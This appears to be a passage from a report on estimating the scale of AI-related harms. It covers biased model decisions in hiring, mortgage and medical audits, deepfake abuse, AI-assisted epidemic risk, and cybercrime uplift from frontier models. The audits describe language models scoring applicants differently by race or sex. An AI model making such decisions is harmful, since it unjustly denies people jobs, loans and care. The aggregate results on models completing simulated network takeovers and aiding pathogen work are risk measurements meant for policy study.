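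Abuse of public figures also harms people who never receive an abusive message. When a reporter drops a story because of threats, her readers lose the story, but a survey of victims won't include them. Posetti and colleagues found that the share of women journalists who self-censored on social media rose from 30% in 2020 to 45% in 2025, though they did not estimate how much of the rise was due to AI.

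### Discriminatory decisions

Rejected applicants seldom learn why they were rejected, so their cases rarely reach the news. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built from news reports favour dramatic events over chronic, diffuse harms. Researchers therefore test for discrimination with audits, in which they send a system many copies of the same application, change only the name or another sign of race or sex, and compare the answers.

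For a 2025 paper in *PNAS Nexus*, Jiafu An and colleagues had five language models score about 361,000 randomized résumés. The models tended to score women higher, and Black men lower, than equally qualified white men. These gaps would change a candidate's chance of passing a typical hiring threshold by one to three percentage points. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) found a statistically significant preference for white-associated names in 85% of the tests in their audit. That percentage doesn't show how many people would be denied a job, because a preference can be statistically significant and still too small to change many hiring decisions.

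Donald Bowen and colleagues (2024) asked language models to judge mortgage applications that varied in the applicant's race and credit score. Black applicants needed scores about 120 points higher than white applicants for the same chance of approval. Telling the models to use no bias removed nearly all of the approval gap, so discrimination in real use depends on instructions that outsiders seldom see.

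Medical audits have found differences too. Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that described the patient differently. The models recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQ patients six to seven times as often as the symptoms justified. All the models in these audits are now well behind the best available.

To get from an audit to a yearly total takes two more numbers:

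harm per year = decisions per year × extra wrongful refusals per decision × cost of each refusal

Suppose AI screens 10 million job applications from Black men in a year, and bias lowers each application's chance of leading to an interview by two percentage points. The applicants lose 200,000 interviews. If each lost interview costs an applicant $500 in delayed or lower earnings, the harm is $100 million. Of these figures, only the two-point gap has any basis in an audit. Employers do not publish how many applications their software rejects, and the cost depends on whether an applicant finds similar work within a week or spends months unemployed. Someone else gets each lost interview, so part of the loss is a transfer, as with stolen money.

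Researchers could estimate the number of people affected in one health care case. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied software that American hospitals used to select patients for extra help. The software predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and it underestimated how ill Black patients were because the health system spent less on them. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 18% to 47%. Tools of this type covered about 200 million people a year, but nobody knows how many hospital stays or deaths the missed help caused, so there is still no total for the harm.

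The harm AI adds may be much smaller than the total. In a field experiment with 83,000 applications to large American employers, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) found that a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. If a model with a two-point bias replaces recruiters with the same bias, AI adds no discrimination overall, but it can still make things worse for certain people. An applicant rejected by one recruiter can try another company, but if every company uses the same model, she may be rejected everywhere.

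The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal shows how much harm wrong decisions can do. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud and ordered them to repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the risk-scoring software the authority used from 2013, which treated lacking Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials reviewed the families with high scores, but the software gave officials no reasons for the scores. Many families fell into debt and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

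The state later recognized about 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000, or at least €1.2 billion in total. The €30,000 is sixty times the harm per case assumed for the lost interviews. The compensation also covers harm the software did not cause, since some accusations came before it and the law at the time led officials to reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small error. The authority was using a fairly simple statistical model years before ChatGPT, so tests of the most capable models would not have caught it.

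### From cases to harm

Governments and health researchers quantify the harm from cases like these in three ways. The most direct is to use an official *unit cost of crime*. In *The Economic and Social Costs of Crime* (2018), the British Home Office added up what an average offence costs in prevention, stolen property, lost work, health care, policing and distress. Rape came to £39,360, and "other sexual offences", a category that includes sexual assault, came to £6,520. The report has no entry for deepfakes, so an analyst has to choose the closest crime, and choosing rape makes the total about six times as high as choosing "other sexual offences".

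*Life satisfaction* is another measure. Researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, then estimate how much an event lowers the rating. The British Treasury's 2021 guidance on wellbeing values a one-point change for one person for one year at £13,000, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. This method can pick up shame or fear that never becomes an illness. Without a survey that follows people before and after someone fakes an image of them, though, researchers can only guess how much the rating drops.

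*Disability weights* come from public health. A weight is the fraction of a healthy year that a person loses by spending a year in some condition, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Joshua Salomon and colleagues (2015) derived a widely used set from some 60,000 people, who read pairs of short descriptions and chose which of the two people was healthier. Harm is then

healthy years lost = victims × weight × duration in years

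If one million victims each lose 0.15 of a healthy year, they lose 150,000 healthy years in total. A person who dies early might lose 30 to 37 healthy years, so this equals roughly 4,000 to 5,000 early deaths.

The 0.15 in that example is an assumption. Salomon and colleagues' weight for moderate anxiety is 0.133. If every victim had moderate anxiety for a year, the total would be 133,000 healthy years lost, equivalent to 3,600 to 4,400 deaths. If only 24% did, matching the proportion treated for anxiety or depression in the UN Women survey, the average weight would fall to 0.032 and the total to 32,000 healthy years, equivalent to about 900 to 1,100 deaths.

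The low figure leaves out harm to victims without a diagnosis. In *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), Caoilte Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe humiliation, violation and loss of control among victims of entirely synthetic images, though they say it is not yet clear whether such images cause a distinct pattern of trauma. Images can also resurface for years, so one year may be too short a period over which to count the harm.

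The Treasury values a healthy year at about £70,000, so the methods can be compared in pounds.

| Method | Assumption | Loss per victim | One million victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit cost of crime | same as "other sexual offences" | £6,520 | £6.5 billion |
| Life satisfaction | half a point lower for a year | £6,500 | £6.5 billion |
| Disability weight | all have moderate anxiety for a year | £9,310 | £9.3 billion |
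| Disability weight | 24% have moderate anxiety for a year | £2,240 | £2.2 billion |

The match between the first two rows means nothing, because the half point is invented and the prices come from different years. The methods are also not fully independent, because the Home Office uses lost healthy years to price distress. Still, the highest result is only about four times the lowest, a much smaller gap than the one between 275 identified victims and 1.5 million reports, so better counts of victims would improve the estimate more than further work on the weights.

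The choice of country matters about as much as the choice of method. At the American figure of $14.2 million per death, the 32,000 healthy years are worth $12 billion to $15 billion, four or five times the British result. Using British values for abuse and American values for epidemic deaths would understate abuse in the comparison, so converting both into deaths first is safer.

Applying the two disability weights to the 1.2 million children in UNICEF's 11 countries gives harm equivalent to about 1,000 to 5,300 deaths a year. Most of this is probably attributable to AI, because few classmates or strangers could have made a convincing fake by hand, although some would have abused the same child in other ways. On the same scale, the $16 billion estimate for AI-attributable fraud worldwide is equivalent to about 1,100 deaths. Sexual deepfakes of children in these 11 countries may therefore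 do as much harm as the money lost to AI fraud worldwide, and including adults and other countries would increase the total. There is no comparable total for harassment, because there is no yearly count, or for discrimination, because the number of decisions is unknown.

### The objection to pricing

Many people think this arithmetic misrepresents the kind of wrong involved. Immanuel Kant held in 1785 that anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while a person has a dignity that nothing can replace. Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) makes the related argument that we value things in different ways, and that respect for a person is not a good to be traded against others. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague and shares it with his friends has wronged her even if she never finds out, in which case every method above puts her loss at zero. A woman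 turned down for a job because of her race has also been treated unjustly, even if she finds a better one the next day.

Putting a price on these harms also allows trade-offs that rights are meant to rule out. If the harm to a million victims is valued at $12 billion, then an image tool that gives its users $13 billion of enjoyment would pass a cost-benefit test. Hardly anyone who opposes such tools would accept that result.

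The standard reply to people who object to pricing these harms is that leaving them out of the total sets their price at zero. An assessor who counts only deaths and stolen money will assign no staff to abusive imagery. Courts already award money for humiliation and discrimination without implying that anyone may buy the right to inflict them. These are good reasons to include the harms in the total, but they don't justify using the price to decide whether to permit the abuse. A government can ban sexual deepfakes and discrimination regardless of the estimates, and still use the estimates to decide how many people should look for them. It can also report the number of people wronged next to the total, so that victims who suffered no measurable loss are still counted.

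## Estimating the expected harm of rare catastrophes

Analysts have no known AI-assisted epidemic to study, so they look at similar past events, ask experts and skilled forecasters for probabilities, or split the event into stages and estimate each one.

### Base rates

The simplest method is to count similar events and divide by the number of years, which gives a *base rate*. No biological attack since 1945 has set off an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, so the base rate is zero, but the true probability could be higher. If it were 3.7% a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no such epidemic in 80 years, so at the usual 95% confidence level the record rules out only probabilities above 3.7%. Laplace's rule of succession adds two imaginary years to the record, one with such an epidemic and one without, which gives a probability of 1 in 82, or about 1.2% a year.

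The result also depends on which events count. The influenza virus that spread in 1977 was almost identical to strains from around 1950, and many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. It killed roughly 700,000 people. If accidents count, the 1977 pandemic is one event in about 80 years.

A base rate can at best describe the risk without AI, because almost all of the years it covers came before capable AI existed. Estimating uplift, or how much AI changes that risk, therefore requires judgment.

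### Asking experts

The largest survey of expert views on this is *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in 2025 by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The participants estimated the risk that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then repeated the forecast under 13 assumptions about what AI could do.

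The median expert put the risk at 0.3% without any assumption. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers. The rise is 1.2 percentage points, so

(1.5% − 0.3%) × 100,000 deaths = 1,200 expected deaths a year

At $14.2 million per death, that is about $17 billion. It is a minimum, because 100,000 deaths is the smallest epidemic the question covers.

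Most participants thought AI would not do this well on the test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers would then imply a risk of 1.5%. But Parry, Williams and colleagues later put a similar question to 77 forecasters in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the two groups differed, but it suggests that people may react more strongly to a capability when asked to imagine it than when it arrives.

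The experts also thought safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, their median forecast was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also blocked attempts to get around their models' restrictions and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. That difference amounts to at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year.

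### Splitting an attack into stages

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates harm by multiplying six quantities: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus, the share whom nobody would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack would start an epidemic, and the number of deaths. Unlike a single forecast, this method shows the reasons behind the estimate, so critics can object to one number without rejecting the rest. The model covers only lone attackers and very small groups.

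In Righetti's main scenario, AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps plan an attack. The yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000. Eleven reviewers (six subject experts and five superforecasters) also estimated the deaths, and their median rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths in his own estimate at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. At $14.2 million each, they would come to $170 billion.

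Righetti's rise in probability, about 0.9 percentage points, is a little smaller than the 1.2 points from the expert survey. The estimated death toll is ten times as high because Righetti assumes an epidemic would kill around 2.5 million people, while the 1,200 figure is based on the minimum of 100,000.

### A trial with novices

Neither estimate applies unless AI gives people these skills. Righetti is also one of the researchers behind the largest laboratory trial of that question. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience. All had internet access, and 77 could also use the best models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on tasks that represent the steps of making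 a virus, using one not known to cause disease.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seems to have helped with some of the work. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the other. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

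The trial is good evidence against a very large effect on novices, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they did not test trained biologists, who can better judge whether an answer is right. The models tested are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst case.

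The result surprised most of the 77 forecasters. Their median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would finish. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%, and superforecasters closest, at 16%. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their forecast of a major human-caused outbreak, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median forecast, which covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks, fell from 0.3% to 0.2% a year. Parry and colleagues also asked what the forecasters would predict if a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median was 0.7% a year.

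Developers think their 2026 models can do more. In June, Anthropic said that without safeguards its Claude Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It again judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon, though "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, points out that this judgement depends heavily on labour-intensive tests. Outsiders cannot easily repeat such tests.

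These findings make the 2025 trial a poor guide to what an attacker could do with an unprotected 2026 model. But they aren't enough to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, which also depends on how many people would try to cause one and how well the safeguards work.

### Forecasts of mass death

Some forecasts cover much larger disasters that AI might cause by any route. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters debated the risks to humanity over several months. Hadshar reports that the median domain expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave 2.13%. For human extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%.

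The two groups agreed much more closely where there was a historical record. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that experts put the chance of a catastrophe from a natural pathogen at 0.85% and superforecasters put it at 1%. Discussion does little to close the gap on AI. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to look for the sources of their disagreement. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%.

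More recent forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports estimates that a panel of AI experts made in May and June 2026 of the chance that, by 2100, AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

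To make these forecasts comparable with yearly harm, the table spreads each one evenly over the years to 2100 and counts a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, about a tenth of the people now alive.

| Forecast of an AI catastrophe | Chance by 2100 | Chance per year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% | 0.028% | 220,000 |
| Domain experts, 2022 | 12% | 0.16% | 1.3 million |
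| Experts, 2026, slow progress | 2% | 0.027% | 220,000 |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | 10% | 0.14% | 1.1 million |

Even the lowest of these totals is more than a hundred times the 1,200 deaths calculated for epidemics. The yearly chance is smaller, but each event kills at least 8,000 times as many people. Spreading the chance evenly across the years is also a simplification. The 2026 panel gave a 1% chance by 2030 under rapid progress, or about 0.2% a year.

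Forecasters who did well on the tournament's short-term questions were no more likely than others to hold any particular view of the long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares experts and superforecasters on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. This counts against the superforecasters on AI progress, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions.

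### Heavy tails

A distribution of harm has a *heavy tail* when rare, very large events account for much of the total. Suppose a certain kind of disaster happens every year, with a 99% chance of killing 100 people and a 1% chance of killing a million. The long-run average is about 10,100 deaths a year, nearly all of them from the million-death years. Someone with 50 years of records has a 61% chance of seeing no such year, and would then estimate the average at 100, about a hundredth of the true average. If the records included one, the estimate would be about 20,000, twice the true average.

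Deaths from influenza pandemics have followed this pattern. By the usual estimates, the 1918 pandemic killed about 50 million people, while those of 1957, 1968 and 1977 together killed about 3 million. The twentieth-century average is over 500,000 deaths a year with 1918 included and about 28,000 without it. The absence of an AI-assisted epidemic so far is therefore weak evidence that the expected harm is small.

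The tail also determines how far the 1,200 deaths understate the harm. A common model for heavy tails is the *power law*. For epidemics that pass 100,000 deaths, it gives

chance that deaths exceed *x* = (100,000 / *x*)^α

A smaller α means a heavier tail. The next table varies only α, with the experts' rise of 1.2 percentage points and a cap of 8 billion deaths held fixed.

| α | An epidemic ten times as large is | Average deaths per epidemic | Expected deaths a year |
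|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times rarer | 200,000 | 2,400 |
| 1 | 10 times rarer | 1.2 million | 15,000 |
| 0.5 | 3.16 times rarer | 57 million | 680,000 |

Nobody knows the right α for engineered epidemics, and there are no past cases to measure it from. The last row may well be too pessimistic, since governments and individuals would react to a disease killing tens of millions of people. But the total varies almost 300-fold even though the probability of an epidemic stays the same, so experts who agreed on that probability could still disagree widely about expected harm.

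Uncertainty about the inputs has a similar effect. Righetti's figure of 14,000 deaths is the median of a range from 1,200 to 305,000. Expected harm is based on the mean, which is higher than the median when the range extends so far upwards. If the estimates follow a lognormal distribution (their logarithms form a bell curve), the mean is about four times the median. The deaths added by AI would then be close to 50,000 a year instead of 12,000.

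The same problem arises when analysts combine the answers of many people. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean gives every answer equal weight, including those from the people most likely to be wrong. The median limits their influence, but it would stay at 5% even if the most worried tenth of researchers were certain of disaster.

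### Whether the guesses are too high

Sceptics argue that these numbers are inflated and that nobody can check them. Forecasters have no past errors to learn from when an event is unprecedented, and a vivid scenario can seem more likely than it is. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that studies of AI-related biological risk were at an early stage and often speculative. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts have no track record on this kind of question and that their answers change substantially with the question's wording. Estimates also depend on who is asked. When the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered almost the same question as the AI researchers, the median was about 50%.

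Past warnings about terrorism partly support the sceptics. In a 2005 survey by the US senator Richard Lugar, experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. No such attack caused mass deaths in that time, but insurgents in Iraq set off truck bombs containing chlorine in 2007, so whether the prediction came true depends on what counts as an attack. The definition of catastrophe in *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a survey of 272 experts, is also vague. It includes "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", which nobody could score reliably.

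Even a precise forecast of a rare event takes a very long time to test. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. It would take about 190 years without an epidemic for the evidence to favour the first expert's estimate by ten to one. By then the technology will have changed many times, and neither estimate will apply.

Researchers can score forecasts of the steps that lead to a catastrophe much sooner, and so far these forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated AI. Forecasters expected novices to gain far more from AI than they did, but they also expected AI to take years longer to match virologists on a written test. Dividing every estimate by ten to correct for exaggeration would therefore be as arbitrary as accepting them all. Trials with newer models and trained biologists would be more useful than another survey about the probability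 of catastrophe, because forecasters could compare their predictions with the results within months.

Until such trials exist, a reasonable range for AI-assisted epidemics is 100 to 50,000 expected deaths a year, or $1.4 billion to $710 billion. The low end assumes that AI accounts for half of the forecast 0.2% annual risk and that an epidemic kills only 100,000 people. The high end is the mean implied by Righetti's scenario, which assumes no new safeguards and AI more capable than the models tested in the 2025 trial. Within that range, 1,200 deaths a year is a usable working figure. It is the experts' estimated rise of 1.2 percentage points in annual risk multiplied by the minimum death toll of 100,000. A rise of only 0.1 points would give the same figure if the average epidemic killed 1.2 million people.

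## Cybercrime, where one model can hold both kinds of harm

Comparing scams with epidemics requires putting a dollar value on deaths. But cyberattacks mostly cost money, whether a thief empties one bank account or malware disables computers at a hundred companies, so an analyst can measure both in dollars. The same AI model may also help with both kinds of attack, because it can write a convincing email for one user and find a flaw in an operating system for another.

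### What cybercrime costs now

Estimates of the worldwide cost of cybercrime run from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. The highest comes from a 2018 RAND Corporation study, whose three models gave totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The last would be about 22% of world output. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) points out that the first two models add up what attackers could destroy without accounting for how likely an attack is. The paper reviews 27 estimates and gives its own, which puts the cost of hacking and online fraud together at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

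About $200 billion of this is losses to businesses and public bodies. The estimate starts from a British government survey of 2,180 businesses, 43% of which had noticed a breach or attack in the past year. Of those, 16% had suffered some material harm, and their worst incident cost them £8,260 on average. That is $726 for every business in the country, including those that lost nothing. Lukosiute and colleagues triple that sum to allow for other incidents in the same year, then multiply it by 1.4 million British businesses, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to scale from the British economy to the world's.

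Losses to individuals make up another $200 billion. In a 2020 survey, about 10,000 American adults had lost an average of $49 each to six kinds of online crime. The calculation assumes that these six make up 30% of online crime against individuals, a share that dates from 2019. Lukosiute and colleagues put the share at 14% for 2024, which would raise the losses to individuals to about $440 billion and the overall total to about $740 billion. Scaling Gallup's $68 billion for American scams up to the world economy in the same way gives about $260 billion, which supports a figure lower than $440 billion for individuals.

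The remaining $100 billion is spending on prevention. Market research firms estimate that the world spends $155 billion to $244 billion a year on computer security. Lukosiute and colleagues count only half of that as prevention, because they assume the other half pays for cleaning up after attacks, which the business losses already include. Their estimate leaves out stolen trade secrets, lost reputation, victims' distress and damage to national security.

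### Why a rise would be hard to detect

If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a 20% rise adds $100 billion, a 2% rise adds $10 billion and a 0.2% rise adds $1 billion. Sums of this size are used to define severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework (hundreds of billions of dollars) and California's law ($1 billion). Criminals could cause a 20% rise just by using existing methods more efficiently. The rough estimate of $16 billion for AI-attributable fraud worldwide would already be a rise of about 3%.

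Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that nobody could detect such rises in the data. Their interval is $900 billion wide, nine times the largest of the three increases. Multiplying the worst business incident by four instead of three would add $67 billion to the total, and there is no good evidence for either multiplier. Losses reported in complaints to the FBI rose by 26% between 2024 and 2025, from $16.6 billion to $20.9 billion, but these totals don't show how much of the rise AI caused, if any.

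They suggest tracking a fixed set of common attacks instead. Analysts would look for AI-written code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in how many workers scam operations hire. A standing panel would then judge whether AI had raised the damage by, say, 20%. This is sensible, but the result would be an expert judgement, much like the forecasts of epidemics. People who give priority to present harms often argue that those harms can be counted, but in cybercrime they can count many of the victims without knowing how much of the damage AI caused.

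### Computer worms

A *worm* is a program that spreads from computer to computer on its own. Two worms released in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, may be the most expensive cyberattacks ever. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) puts the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. Both relied on *exploits* (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) that the US National Security Agency had developed and hackers had leaked in April 2017.

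Either attack could have been much worse. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that halted it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think slightly different versions could have cost around $100 billion. Security has improved since, so they use $150 billion as a rough upper limit for a worm today.

They argue that the exploit is by far the hardest part of making such a worm. It has to take control of a computer remotely, without the user clicking anything, and work on more than 10 million machines. Brokers pay $1 million to $9 million for exploits like this. Halstead and Righetti ask what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write such an exploit in three months of full-time work. Their survey suggests there are 10,000 to 100,000 such hackers.

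The model sorts attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, Halstead and Righetti multiply the chance that its members could release a destructive worm by the chance that at least one of them would want to. The result, *p*, is the probability that the class attacks within a year. The five probabilities combine as follows:

chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)

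Adding the classes' probabilities would count a year with two attackers twice. If three classes each had a 10% chance of attacking and the other two had none, the formula would give 27%, while adding would give 30%. Given the likely damage, the AI capability adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion of expected harm a year. This estimate counts only the first big worm in a year, and it assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI and that anyone can download the model without safeguards.

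As a check, they worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey eight cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters. They recruited experts who were easy to reach, and only four of them took part in a second round. The median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41% if AI had this capability, about 3.5 times the chance without it. The median superforecaster put it at 15%, three times the chance without it.

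The survey also asked how much damage all worms would cause in a year. With the AI capability, the median expert's expected damage rose from $15 billion to $67 billion, and the median superforecaster's from $10 billion to $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti summarize this as a two- to fivefold rise, to tens of billions of dollars, but they find the starting figures implausible. Only two worms since 2009 have cost $1 billion or more, both in 2017, which suggests expected damage of about $1 billion a year.

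Extreme outcomes explain part of the gap. The median respondent in each group gave about a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, even without better AI. If damage in that range averaged $3 trillion, this would add $3 billion a year to expected damage, although Halstead and Righetti doubt that a worm could cost more than $150 billion. The historical record may understate expected damage, because 16 years of records can easily miss the largest events. Still, a two- to fivefold rise from $1 billion would add only $1 billion to $4 billion, which fits the model better than the survey's totals do.

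### The power grid

Cyberattacks on electricity supplies are a more familiar fear. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (Matthew van der Merwe, July 2026) estimates that an attacker would have to leave around 100 million people without power for about a week to cause $100 billion of economic damage. That is some 10,000 times the disruption caused by any cyberattack on a grid so far.

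Van der Merwe considers two ways attackers could do this, by physically damaging critical equipment or by starting a cascading blackout and keeping it going. Neither depends on a single difficult step that AI might suddenly make easy, the way a worm depends on its exploit. The attackers would need to coordinate many skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. A few states may already be able to do that, but fear of retaliation restrains them outside wartime. An AI that let unskilled attackers do it would probably pose worse dangers in other fields, so van der Merwe considers the $100 billion scenario a poor trigger for costly safeguards. Attacks causing $10 billion in losses look much easier and may make a more useful threshold.

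Fear of retaliation does not prevent accidents. Former officials interviewed for Axios' *The Big One* (2026) tended to think that accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack. Hackers linked to the Chinese government have already broken into American infrastructure. The acting US undersecretary of energy said in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) that expanding the grid to supply AI gives attackers more targets.

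The $100 billion also leaves out deaths. A week without power for 100 million people could plausibly kill thousands, and at $14.2 million each, about 7,000 deaths would double the harm. Van der Merwe's summary gives no yearly probability for the attack, so we can't calculate its expected harm to compare with the figure for worms.

### One model for small and large attacks

Anterola and colleagues put both kinds of attack into one calculation. They divide the $500 billion baseline among ten routes, from phishing by unskilled criminals to state operations. They apply their expected-harm formula to each route to estimate what would change if the public had access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. In their central estimate, AI increases the number of attacks and makes them more likely to succeed for all but the most advanced attackers, but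 it doesn't change the damage per successful attack.

Their evidence of the model's abilities comes from tests on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into and take over. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten. No model from before 2026 had completed all 32.

The result is $67.9 billion of added harm a year, or about 14% of the baseline. Common attacks that need little skill, such as phishing and off-the-shelf malware, account for $49.65 billion of it, or 73%. The other $18.25 billion comes from skilled criminal groups and states. If these figures are right, AI adds almost three times as much harm through common attacks as through skilled ones.

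But the split between common and skilled attacks is an assumption. Anterola and colleagues chose numbers for the ten routes so that they would add up to $500 billion, and many other choices would have reached the same total. They acknowledge that the dominance of common attacks is "a modelling choice rather than an independent finding". If they had assigned half as much of the baseline to common attacks, the added harm from those attacks would fall to about $25 billion, and the harm from skilled attacks would rise. The overall result is also proportional to the baseline, so it would be $14 billion if cybercrime now costs $100 billion a year and $136 billion if it costs $1 trillion.

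The split is also by attackers' skill rather than the size of each attack's damage. A gang that encrypts a small firm's files for ransom counts as skilled, yet such attacks are frequent and each does limited damage. Part of the $18.25 billion is therefore frequent harm too, so tail risk may make up much less than 27% of the total.

### Adding defence

Defenders can use AI to filter emails, find flaws and respond to break-ins, but the $67.9 billion total doesn't include any benefit from this. Anterola and colleagues recalculate the total, assuming that defensive AI prevents some of the added harm from common attacks.

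| Added harm from common attacks that defence prevents | Common attacks | Skilled attacks | Total | Common share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $49.7 billion | $18.3 billion | $67.9 billion | 73% |
| 25% | $37.2 billion | $18.3 billion | $55.5 billion | 67% |
| 50% | $24.8 billion | $18.3 billion | $43.1 billion | 58% |
| 75% | $12.4 billion | $18.3 billion | $30.7 billion | 40% |
| All | $0 | $18.3 billion | $18.3 billion | 0% |

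Common attacks account for most of the added harm until defence prevents about 63% of the harm they add. The table includes defence only against common attacks because large technology companies see huge numbers of them and can learn to block them. This is the researchers' judgement and isn't based on measurements. If defence worked equally well against skilled attackers, common attacks would still account for 73% of the added harm.

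Defensive AI could also prevent crimes that would have happened without any AI. If it cut existing cybercrime by 14%, it would offset the entire $67.9 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues accept that AI's net effect could be beneficial but expect the benefits to be uneven. Large companies and rich countries account for most security spending, while small firms, hospitals and poorer countries may get little protection.

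The risk from worms depends a lot on timing. AI helps attackers write exploits and helps software companies write fixes, but users still have to install the fixes. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% of installations of widely used software get a fix within two weeks to three months. They therefore expect new AI capabilities to raise the risk at first. Later, companies can use the same AI to find flaws before releasing software, which might start to help defenders after six to twelve months. A new capability could therefore make the first few months much more dangerous even if it makes little difference over several years.

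### Small attacks against large ones

| Estimate | Added harm a year |
|---|---|
| Common attacks, no defence | $49.7 billion |
| Common attacks, defence prevents 75% | $12.4 billion |
| AI-attributable fraud worldwide | $16 billion |
| Worms, Halstead and Righetti's model | $1–10 billion |
| Worms, median superforecaster | $23 billion |
| Worms, median expert | $52 billion |

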